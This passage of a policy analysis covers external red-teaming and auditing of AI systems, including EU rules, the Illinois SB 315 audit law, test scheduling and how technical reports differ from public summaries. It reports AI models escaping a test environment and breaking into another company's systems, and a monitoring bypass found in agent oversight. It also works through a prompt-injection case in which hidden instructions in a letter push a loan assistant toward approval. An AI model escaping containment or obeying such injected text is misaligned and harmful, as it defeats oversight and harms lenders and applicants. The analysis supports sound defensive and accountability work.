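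These exceptions could remove much of the rule's effect. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, so a developer could plausibly search for an evaluator and find none. A developer that releases many small updates might also argue that each is comparable to the last, even though the changes add up. The access rule is loose as well. Charnock and colleagues observe in their earlier paper on access that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

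The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that refuses to sign the code must still adversarially test any model with systemic risk, but its own staff may do the testing.

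### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone further than the EU in setting an interval, but SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires a compliance audit rather than a red-team exercise. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. That description is misleading because the auditor examines the developer's compliance, not the models themselves.

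The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold as of July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model but do not need an auditor. The law does not cover hospitals, employers or lenders that only use AI, even if their systems could do serious harm.

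From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the protection of unreleased models, risks from the company's own use of its models, and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The duty to have a yearly audit starts on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer met these obligations and the related reporting duties.

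The developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the statute does not say that the approach must include a red team. If a developer promises a yearly external red-team exercise in its framework, the state can fine it for breaking that promise, and the auditor would check that the exercise took place. A vague framework is safer for the company, so the law gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a developer writing that it "may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit.

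#### What the auditor may see

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

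The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls in detail, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority, but it need not include any results from model tests. The report should describe how the auditor worked, what kinds of information it reviewed, who took part and what conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor signs the report.

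#### What the public and the state receive

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. But the statute sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first summaries may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The developer may remove passages only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of its redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

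The developer also sends the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. If they request access, the statute again provides for a report "with redactions". DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit, but the law does not say how officials would get one. Officials who suspect that a company has removed too much will have to challenge the redactions without seeing the removed text.

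Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Such a company may worry more about a public finding of non-compliance than about the fine.

#### Opposition and the New York precedent

New York's legislature originally passed a similar audit duty in its RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the provision was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety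 standards.

The NYU centre replies that 2028 leaves time to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It adds that the audit is modest, because it covers compliance with the developer's own framework, not the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. This answers the trade groups well, but it also shows how much the law leaves out. An auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of safety to check whether a company held a promised review, but a law that required companies to pass a red-team exercise would need one.

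Federal action could still change the arrangement. SB 315 lets developers follow a federal standard instead if its audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the comparable provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. It also thinks the audit duty may leave SB 315 more exposed to a federal challenge than other AI safety laws. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors of large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

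### Pledges, policies and contracts

The White House pledges are due before the Illinois audits begin. On December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until December 31 to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor, both "to monitor model safety". By then the companies will also announce their plans for introducing technical controls, including ones that keep models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

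Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by only signing a contract. "Monitor" might suggest a continuing role, but it could mean anything from reading the company's paperwork to attacking its models.

Companies' own policies are looser still. In the three that Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". These passages set no interval and let the company decide whether the condition is met.

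A contract can require more than any of these policies. If the lender sold its scoring software to a bank, the bank could insist on a yearly external red-team exercise with a stated scope and stop buying if the lender skipped it. Loan applicants would have no right to enforce that contract and might never hear of it.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Suppose the lender's red team finishes in January, the lender fixes every serious flaw, and it then updates the system once a month. Assume that each update has a 5% chance of adding a new serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that a given update is harmless is 0.95. The chance that all twelve are harmless is 0.95 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.54. So the chance of at least one new flaw by the end of the year is:

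1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

The 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that one update adds a serious flaw | After 3 updates | After 6 updates | After 12 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |

A lender that rarely changes anything important can reasonably rely on a test for longer than one that keeps adding features, but it may not be obvious which changes are important. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a staff member attack the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the flaws the tester found was that changing a single setting would route an agent's activity around the monitoring entirely.

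More frequent testing finds flaws sooner but does not make a bad update less likely. With quarterly tests, the lender would still have a 46% chance of introducing at least one serious flaw during the year. If every test caught every new flaw and the lender fixed it at once, the chance that the system had a serious flaw on a random day would be about 27% with yearly tests and 10% with quarterly ones.

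Tests miss some flaws, and a lender with a fixed budget would have to make quarterly tests shorter. Suppose a thorough yearly test catches 90% of the serious flaws present. A new flaw would then survive for nearly eight months on average. Quarterly tests would reduce that average to five months if each caught half of the flaws, but would raise it to nine months if each caught only 30%. The two schedules would give the same average if each quarterly test caught about a third of the flaws.

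This comparison overstates the value of short tests because it assumes that a flaw missed in March is as likely as any other to be found in June. Testers with little time tend to find obvious weaknesses, so four hurried teams could all miss the same subtle flaw. The lender would do better to keep one long exercise a year and add short tests than to split the long one into four short ones.

A result can also go out of date when the system does not change, because attackers develop new methods. CAISI's newly developed attacks, for example, succeeded far more often than known ones against the same model. The calculation above counts only flaws that the lender introduces, so it probably understates the problem.

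### Yearly, triggered, unannounced or continuous

Charnock, Williams and colleagues compare ways of timing embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a frontier developer's systems, staff and documents. Most of their arguments also apply to red-teaming, although the lender has less money than a frontier developer and its systems probably change more slowly.

The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that nobody has to decide whether to test. A company that chooses its own timing may test when it expects good results and delay when it doesn't. Regular exercises also let testers check whether earlier fixes still work, and both sides can reuse their agreements and security arrangements. A year fits the way companies budget, but there is no technical reason for that interval. Large EU financial firms, for instance, undergo threat-led penetration tests less often than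 once a year. A fixed schedule also has drawbacks, because it gives a company time to tidy up its documents and coach its staff, and a major change may come the week after the testers leave.

Event-triggered tests deal with that last problem. The parties agree in advance which developments will bring the testers back, such as a more capable model, new tools or permissions for an AI agent, or a serious incident. But testers usually rely on the company to report these events, and the company may disagree with them about whether a change is big enough to require a test. Triggers such as a serious incident also come too late to prevent the harm, though an investigation could help prevent another incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,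 then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned two days and needed six, and they still could not query the model involved.

Unannounced tests show how a system works on an ordinary day. Inspectors use them for nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and restaurant hygiene. At the lender, they would be most useful for testing the case officers. If officers knew only that forged applications might arrive at some point in the spring, their approval rate would be better evidence of how they normally work than the results of the half-day session with volunteers. The lender would have to change its rules of engagement, which forbid deceiving staff outside the session. Surprise adds much less to tests of the scoring model, because the model itself does not behave differently when a test is announced. It also raises costs, since the company must provide access, supervision and staff at short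 notice.

Continuous assessment removes the gaps between visits. Resident assessors can follow a fix until it works, investigate a change on the day it happens and avoid relearning the system each year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point to US nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors, and to the largest American banks, where supervisors are permanently on site. Those inspectors and supervisors work for the government, however, while AI assessors work under an agreement with the company they assess. Resident assessors may also soften their judgement after months among the same colleagues, although off-site reviewers can provide some protection.

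For frontier developers, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, mainly because these companies often deploy new models internally, give them more tools and change how they monitor them. Where a continuous presence isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic reviews with follow-up after important events, though they don't consider this equivalent to continuous assessment. They concede that the cost of permanent assessors would be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews work as well, but they expect this to be uncommon at frontier developers.

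Illinois requires an outside audit once a year and relies on developers' own reports between audits. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The lender could correct that weakness at modest cost. It could keep its yearly exercise, rerun the successful attacks automatically after every update, and call two of the testers back for a few days whenever it changed the language model, accepted a new type of document or let the software decide more cases without an officer. The automatic tests would catch old flaws that had returned, while the testers looked for new ones. But unless the supplier's contract required it to announce changes to the language model, the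 lender might not know when to call the testers back.

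## The technical report and the executive summary compared

When the lender's exercise ends, the four testers write a technical report for the engineers who will fix the system. The lender also wants a shorter document about the same work for its board, and perhaps for a regulator or the public. Engineers have to reproduce an attack to fix the weakness behind it. A board member or a loan applicant doesn't need that detail, but would want to know how hard the testers tried, what they managed to do and what is still wrong.

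### Field by field

No general standard sets required contents for either document after a voluntary exercise like the lender's, but several models exist. *Annual Red Team* recommends a detailed report with the findings, the vulnerabilities that testers exploited, the steps in each successful attack, and possible fixes. It also recommends linking every finding to the threat model, because an unanticipated attack points to a gap in the company's planning. For a public summary, Charnock and colleagues suggest including the scope, main findings, assessors' access, important limitations and recommendations, without detailed evidence. EU rules for tests on large financial firms list the contents of both kinds of document. The table draws on these models and fills their gaps with what a reader could reasonably expect.

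| Field | Technical report | What normally survives into the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope and exclusions | Every component and version tested, with reasons for omissions | The systems tested, in general terms, and sometimes the main exclusions |
| Access | Accounts, documents, logs, query limits and any help the testers received | A short description, such as "black-box access" |
| Methods | Tools, inputs, number of attempts and time spent on each scenario | The types of attack |
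| Attack steps | The full sequence for each attack | Nothing that a reader could copy |
| Evidence | Logs, screenshots, inputs and outputs | Little or nothing |
| Success rates | Attempts and successes for each attack | At most an overall average |
| Severity | A rating for each finding, with reasons | The number of findings at each level |
| Affected components | The exact service, setting or model version | The broad function, such as "document handling" |
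| Fixes | The recommended change and its priority | A general plan, or a statement that the company has acted |
| Retest results | The old and new attacks that testers tried, with the results | Whether a retest took place |
| Remaining risk | Attacks that still work, and suspected weaknesses that nobody managed to exploit | A general warning that no test finds everything |

The executive summary omits attack steps and evidence, presumably because they are the fields an attacker could use most directly. Most readers lose little by this, but they can't check whether a finding is as serious, or as minor, as the summary suggests.

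Failed attacks are easier to overlook. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets detailed rules for threat-led penetration tests, requires testers to record the attack paths and techniques that failed as well as those that worked. *Annual Red Team* calls for only the steps of successful attacks. If the lender's testers spent five days trying to corrupt the credit bureau feed and failed, that would be good evidence that the feed is hard to corrupt, but a report limited to successful attacks would not show that they had tried.

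The financial rules are less useful for success rates. Under these rules, testers record whether they reached each "flag", or agreed target. An attack on a language model that worked once in a hundred attempts would count as "reached", just like one that worked ninety times, so AI testers also need to report the number of attempts.

Readers also need to know what help the testers had. In a financial test, the firm can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and both the technical report and the summary must disclose it. The same information would help readers judge the lender's results. If the testers needed the assistant's internal instructions to make an attack work, an ordinary applicant might find the attack much harder. If they saw only the upload page and found nothing, that would be weak evidence of security.

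The number of findings depends on how the testers group them. Ten differently worded prompts that exploit the same weakness could count as one finding or ten, so "three high-severity findings" means little unless the reader knows the counting rule.

### Threat-led penetration testing in EU finance

Large financial firms in the EU already work with several layers of reports. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework describes how to carry them out. The tests cover a firm's staff as well as its systems, and don't have to involve AI.

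According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the large banks that the ECB selects must undergo such a test at least every three years, although the ECB can change the interval. They may use only external testers. FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from Austria's financial regulator, lists more ordinary security tests of critical systems and services at least once a year. The reports described below come from the three-yearly tests, not the annual ones.

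Testers attack the bank's systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the blue team, the staff who defend the systems, does not. Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers give the control team their technical report, and the control team passes it to the blue team and to test managers at the authority overseeing the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks the testers to describe what they compromised, the path they took and any help they received.

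The blue team then writes its own account. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) calls for log entries, evidence of the attack and a timeline of the defenders' actions alongside the testers'. The lender's exercise has no equivalent report, because its testers work on a copy of the system that nobody is defending. The testers can show that an attack works, but not whether the lender's staff would notice it.

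The two teams replay the attack together and discuss what else the testers could have done. Once the authority has checked that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. If the authority approves these, it signs an attestation.

| Document | Author | Main readers | Information about weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red team report | The testers | The bank's control team and blue team, and the authority's test managers | Every vulnerability, its severity and cause, and the attack path |
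| Test summary | The bank | Its senior management and the authority | The main vulnerabilities, causes and fixes, without technical detail |
| Remediation plan | The bank | The authority and the bank's supervisor | Each shortcoming, the planned fix, the expected completion and the staff responsible |
| Attestation | The authority | The bank, and other authorities that accept the test | None |

The summary has to cover 15 subjects, including attack paths, techniques and the root causes of successful attacks, but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) says that it should leave out detailed technical findings, which are "highly sensitive and for the entity only". The bank must therefore decide how much detail it can give about an attack without showing readers how to repeat it. The guidance also tells banks to highlight the defences that testers could not get past, so the summary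 covers failed attacks as well.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), the authorities' test managers may ask for versions of the reports without sensitive information, such as machine names and IP addresses. Presumably they would do so because every extra copy of a technical report could leak.

The attestation is the shortest document. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) has spaces for the dates, the functions in scope, the length of active testing and the documents that the authority examined, but none for findings. A bank whose testers reached every target could receive the same text as a bank whose testers reached none. The attestation does imply that an authority has approved a plan to fix whatever the testers found. An authority can also refuse to issue one, for instance if the bank's defenders learned about the test while it was under way.

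This system has two weaknesses that AI red-teaming should avoid. First, the technical report, the summary and the attestation need not include retest results. The supervisor learns from the remediation plan what the bank intends to do, but somebody has to check later whether it worked. Second, the summary can arrive late, because the bank may submit it 18 weeks after the last attack, or later if the authority's own check is slow. In 18 weeks, a lender that updated its AI system every month would have changed it four times.

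The regulation's articles on these documents do not list the public as a recipient, so a bank's customers may never learn that a test took place.

### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Technology companies use a different pair of reports, developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which are based on audits of their controls rather than on attacks. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses how a company such as a cloud provider protects the data it handles for other organisations. The examination usually covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months to a year.

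A SOC 2 report contains the accountant's opinion, a statement by management and a description of the system. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also lists the controls, the tests of each one and the results. The AICPA restricts these reports to readers who know enough about the service to interpret them, mainly customers, prospective customers and regulators. Companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. A SOC 3 report, which anyone may read, includes the opinion, management's statement and a short account of the system, but not the tests or their results.

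Suppose an accountant checks the login accounts of 25 former employees and finds that the company closed two of them late. The accountant may still conclude that the controls worked well enough overall and give a clean opinion. A customer with the SOC 2 report can read about the two late closures and decide whether they matter, but someone who downloads the SOC 3 report from the company's website sees only the clean opinion.

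An advantage of the SOC 3 report over the summary of a threat-led test is that it carries the opinion of the accountant who did the work. Under DORA, the bank writes the test summary itself, although an authority has to approve it. The lender's public summary would have neither safeguard unless the lender agreed to one with its testers.

### Four levels of public disclosure

The decision about how much to tell the public is separate from the decision about how much to tell the regulator. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments, and assume that the developer receives the full findings at every level.

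At the lowest level of disclosure, the public learns nothing, not even that an assessment took place. This keeps vulnerabilities and trade secrets confidential and spares the developer embarrassment, so more companies may agree to let assessors in. The developer can still fix the problems the assessors find. But outsiders cannot judge the quality of the assessment or press the developer to act on problems they don't know about.

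The next level is a statement that gives the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the assessment. This prevents assessments from happening entirely in secret and reveals almost nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could create a false sense of security if people take participation as a sign of good results. A bank that quoted its DORA attestation in an advertisement would invite the same mistake.

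A summary report adds the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations. It takes less work to prepare and check than a detailed report. If assessments were similar enough, a standard rating scale could let readers compare developers or follow one developer over time. The developer could also publish a response that names who will carry out each recommendation and by when. However, readers cannot examine the evidence, and the developer and assessor may disagree about what belongs in the summary. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which the developer might want to omit because nobody came to harm, even though it exposed an important weakness.

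A detailed report includes the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions. Readers can distinguish a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one, and other developers can learn how the assessors found a weakness. However, a detailed report takes more preparation, is more likely to expose sensitive information and leads to longer arguments over redactions. Developers may also be less willing to take part.

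An agreement may include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think this could persuade more developers to participate, but it would also let them keep bad results from the public. If readers knew that a developer had planned a full report and then used the clause, they could reasonably suspect that a statement giving only the purpose and dates concealed bad findings.

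A long report can still leave readers unsure what is missing. METR and Redwood Research published a detailed account of their investigation at OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that it leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues therefore put more weight on clear commitments about what assessors will disclose than on a report's length.

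### Reporting standards and company commitments

Financial firms know in advance which fields a report must contain, whereas AI developers have had much more freedom. Lee (2024) observed in *No Safety Without Standards* that companies decided for themselves how much to reveal about their red-team results and the changes they made to their models in response. Lee proposed that developers send the results, with detailed logs of their fixes, to a central body that would compare reports on different models. The proposal relied on the 2023 presidential order, which has since been rescinded.

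Later rules call for more disclosure, but mostly about how developers manage risk. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public summaries of the Illinois audits need not contain any test results.

Charnock and colleagues make the most specific proposal for a public report. They want assessors to describe their methods, findings and evidence. Assessors would also explain any terms of the agreement that limited their access, independence or freedom to report, and state whether redactions affected their conclusions. These last two requirements would suit a red-team summary well, because a reader could learn that something important was missing without learning what it was.

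Companies' own commitments are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks, with transparency as one part of governance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

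A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that the low scores are not due only to impossible demands. The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would score 75%. Governance may be easier to improve because companies can borrow from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier models are still being developed.

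Two of the weaknesses the study identifies are directly relevant to red-team summaries. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red-teaming. A company that hasn't promised to do this kind of red-teaming has no results it must disclose. The other weakness is hedged wording such as "may consider", which would leave little for outsiders or an auditor in Illinois to check.

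The scores should be read with some caution because Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the company kept it or how well. A company with good practices and a short framework would therefore score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written down, so the study is better evidence about public accountability than about safety. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

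### One finding in three versions

The lender's testers report that an applicant can manipulate the assistant by hiding instructions in an uploaded letter. The technical report might describe the finding like this, with the files, wordings and logs in an appendix:

> Finding 7, rated high severity, is that text in an applicant's letter can change the assistant's recommendation. The testers prepared 20 fictitious applications that the assistant consistently recommended refusing, then added instructions invisible to a human reader to a letter in each. They tried 12 wordings on every application, and the assistant recommended approval in 74 of the 240 attempts (31%). The best wording worked on 16 of the 20 applications, and at least one wording worked on 19. The upload service passes all the text in a letter to the assistant, which cannot reliably tell an applicant's text from the lender's instructions.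 In the staff session, six case officers each reviewed five files with a manipulated recommendation and approved 11 of the 30. The lender has since added a filter that removes invisible text, and when the testers repeated the original 240 attempts, 5 succeeded (2%). The filter does not stop visible instructions, and four new visible wordings tried on the same 20 applications succeeded in 18 of 80 attempts (23%). The testers recommend showing officers the original figures beside each summary.

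DORA does not require the lender to submit anything after a voluntary exercise, but suppose it writes a version for its regulator along the same lines as a bank's test summary:

> Someone posing as a loan applicant could make the document assistant recommend approving an application that it would otherwise recommend refusing. The testers did this, and case officers did not always notice the error. The testers rated the finding high. It occurs because the assistant can treat text in an applicant's documents as instructions. The lender has installed a filter and, by 30 June, will also show officers the original figures beside each summary. The head of lending operations is responsible for this change.

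The public summary could be shorter still:

> Independent specialists tested the lender's systems for four weeks. They identified an issue in document handling, and the lender acted promptly. In a retest, the attacks that had revealed the issue were over 90% less successful.

Every sentence in the public version is true. Successes with the original attacks fell 93%, from 74 to 5. But the public version omits that new attacks succeeded ten times as often as the old ones in the same retest.

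| Question | Technical report | Regulator's version | Public summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What could an attacker achieve? | A recommendation to approve a bad loan | The same | Cannot tell |
| How often did the attack work before the fix? | 31% of attempts, or 80% with the best wording | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Did case officers catch the error? | They missed it in 11 of 30 files | Not always | Cannot tell |
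| Does the filter stop new attacks? | No, 23% succeeded | Cannot tell | Cannot tell, though the 90% figure suggests that it does |
| What does the lender still have to do? | Show officers the original figures | The same, with a deadline and a person responsible | Cannot tell |
| Has a real applicant already done this? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Even readers of the technical report cannot answer the last question, because the testers used fictitious applicants on a copy of the system. To answer it, the lender would have to search its past applications for hidden text.

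Most of the other answers would not help anyone carry out the attack. The lender could add to its public summary that new attacks still succeeded in 18 of 80 attempts, without revealing how any of them were worded. Fraudsters would learn from this figure that the weakness still existed, so the lender might reasonably wait to publish it until its officers had seen the original figures.

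## Reasons and rules for keeping technical findings confidential

Companies withhold technical findings to keep them from attackers, to protect trade secrets and personal data, to avoid creating evidence for lawsuits, and to let testers and staff speak freely. Most of these are reasons to keep findings from the public but not from a regulator.

### Help for attackers

One reason to keep technical findings confidential is that a report could save a criminal weeks of work. This reason holds only if attackers don't already know the method and it still works when they read about it. If the flaw can be fixed quickly, the method will soon stop working. For example, the lender now filters out invisible text, so it could describe that trick with little risk.

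Many flaws in AI products are of this ordinary kind. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. She is quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop on outside testing.

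Visible instructions, which the filter doesn't stop, are a harder problem. If the lender waited for a complete fix before telling anyone, it might wait for years. Meanwhile, other lenders with similar assistants would each have to discover the weakness for themselves, and a criminal who found a working attack at one lender could try it at all of them.

Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination between developers might have prevented this.

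Supporters of secrecy can reply that warning other defenders helps little if they can't fix the weakness either. That is a good reason to withhold the exact wording of an attack, but a weaker reason to hide the type of attack. A lender that knew its assistant might obey instructions in an applicant's letter could show loan officers the original figures or stop the assistant from recommending large loans, without needing a working attack. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses to Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that nobody can fully patch. The industry blocks known Spectre attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make new ones harder.

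### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and security researchers have spent three decades developing coordinated disclosure, a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. A researcher who finds a flaw first tells the company that can fix it. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree when to publish. Once the fix is available, they describe the flaw publicly, often with a number from a shared catalogue so that customers can check whether they are protected. If the company does nothing, the researcher may publish after a deadline, which gives the company a reason to act.

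When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon can contact them all and help them release their fixes together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders has improved security in several industries and greatly sped up the release of fixes.

This procedure suits AI systems less well. Because a model may resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth, it can be hard to tell when a flaw has been fixed. Customers who use a model over the internet may not know which version they have, so they can't always check whether a published flaw affects them.

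It is also unclear whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that people who find AI flaws lack the rules penetration testers have about whom to notify and when. A flaw in a rented model affects its developer and every company that has built a product on it. The lender's testers could tell the lender and its supplier, but only the supplier would know who the other customers were.

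Sinha and colleagues recommend longer deadlines and wider coordination for weaknesses that nobody can patch. However, a longer deadline helps only if somebody acts before it expires. The lender and its supplier could agree to warn other customers as soon as a workaround exists, and to withhold working attacks for longer.

### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, nine allowed public disclosure and three let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A tester who wanted to warn five developers would usually have to fill in five different forms.

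Their proposed alternative, FLARE-AI, is a single form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tester first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions follow. The tester can then download the report or send it to chosen developers, security agencies and databases in a machine-readable format.

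This would make it easier for the lender's testers to warn several model developers about visible instructions, if the rules of engagement allowed it. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. The organisations that receive the reports still have to keep them safe.

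Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may also discourage developers from working together on flaws. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that US states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Such permission would remove a legal obstacle, but a developer might still prefer not to tell a rival about its weaknesses.

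### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Flaw reports depend on people's willingness to send them. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow certain rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to independent testers. Their terms often prohibited the attacks that safety tests require, and AI companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

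Under the proposal from that review, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, companies would commit to protecting good-faith research even when it exposed them to criticism. Researchers would commit to protecting privacy and to avoiding harm to users or disruption to the business.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party does. The safe harbour is meant to fill a gap in a 2022 policy under which the US Justice Department stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says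 this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for discrimination, for example, might not count as security research.

A safe harbour from the lender would mainly help uninvited researchers, because the lender's hired testers already have its permission. The hired testers would benefit more if the language model's supplier adopted one, because its terms also bind them.

A safe harbour doesn't necessarily give testers the right to publish immediately. Anthropic, for instance, tells researchers in its disclosure policy not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. It says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Without a deadline, though, a disagreement about timing could keep a finding private indefinitely.

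### Trade secrets

A good technical report may describe how a system is built, its owner's instructions to it and the thresholds it uses to make decisions. Competitors could copy these details, and companies that expected publication might give testers less access. These are reasonable grounds for withholding source code or a lender's scoring formula, but they apply to much less of the report than companies may claim. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better assistant from knowing that an attack worked in 31% of attempts.

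If customers would leave on learning that a product's failure rates make it less safe than they had thought, that is a reason to tell them, though a company might argue that the risk of losing customers makes the rates commercially valuable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warn that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic features of a system are proprietary. Requiring companies to justify each redaction separately is one way to limit such claims. Illinois does this in part by requiring developers to explain their redactions.

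### Personal and third-party data

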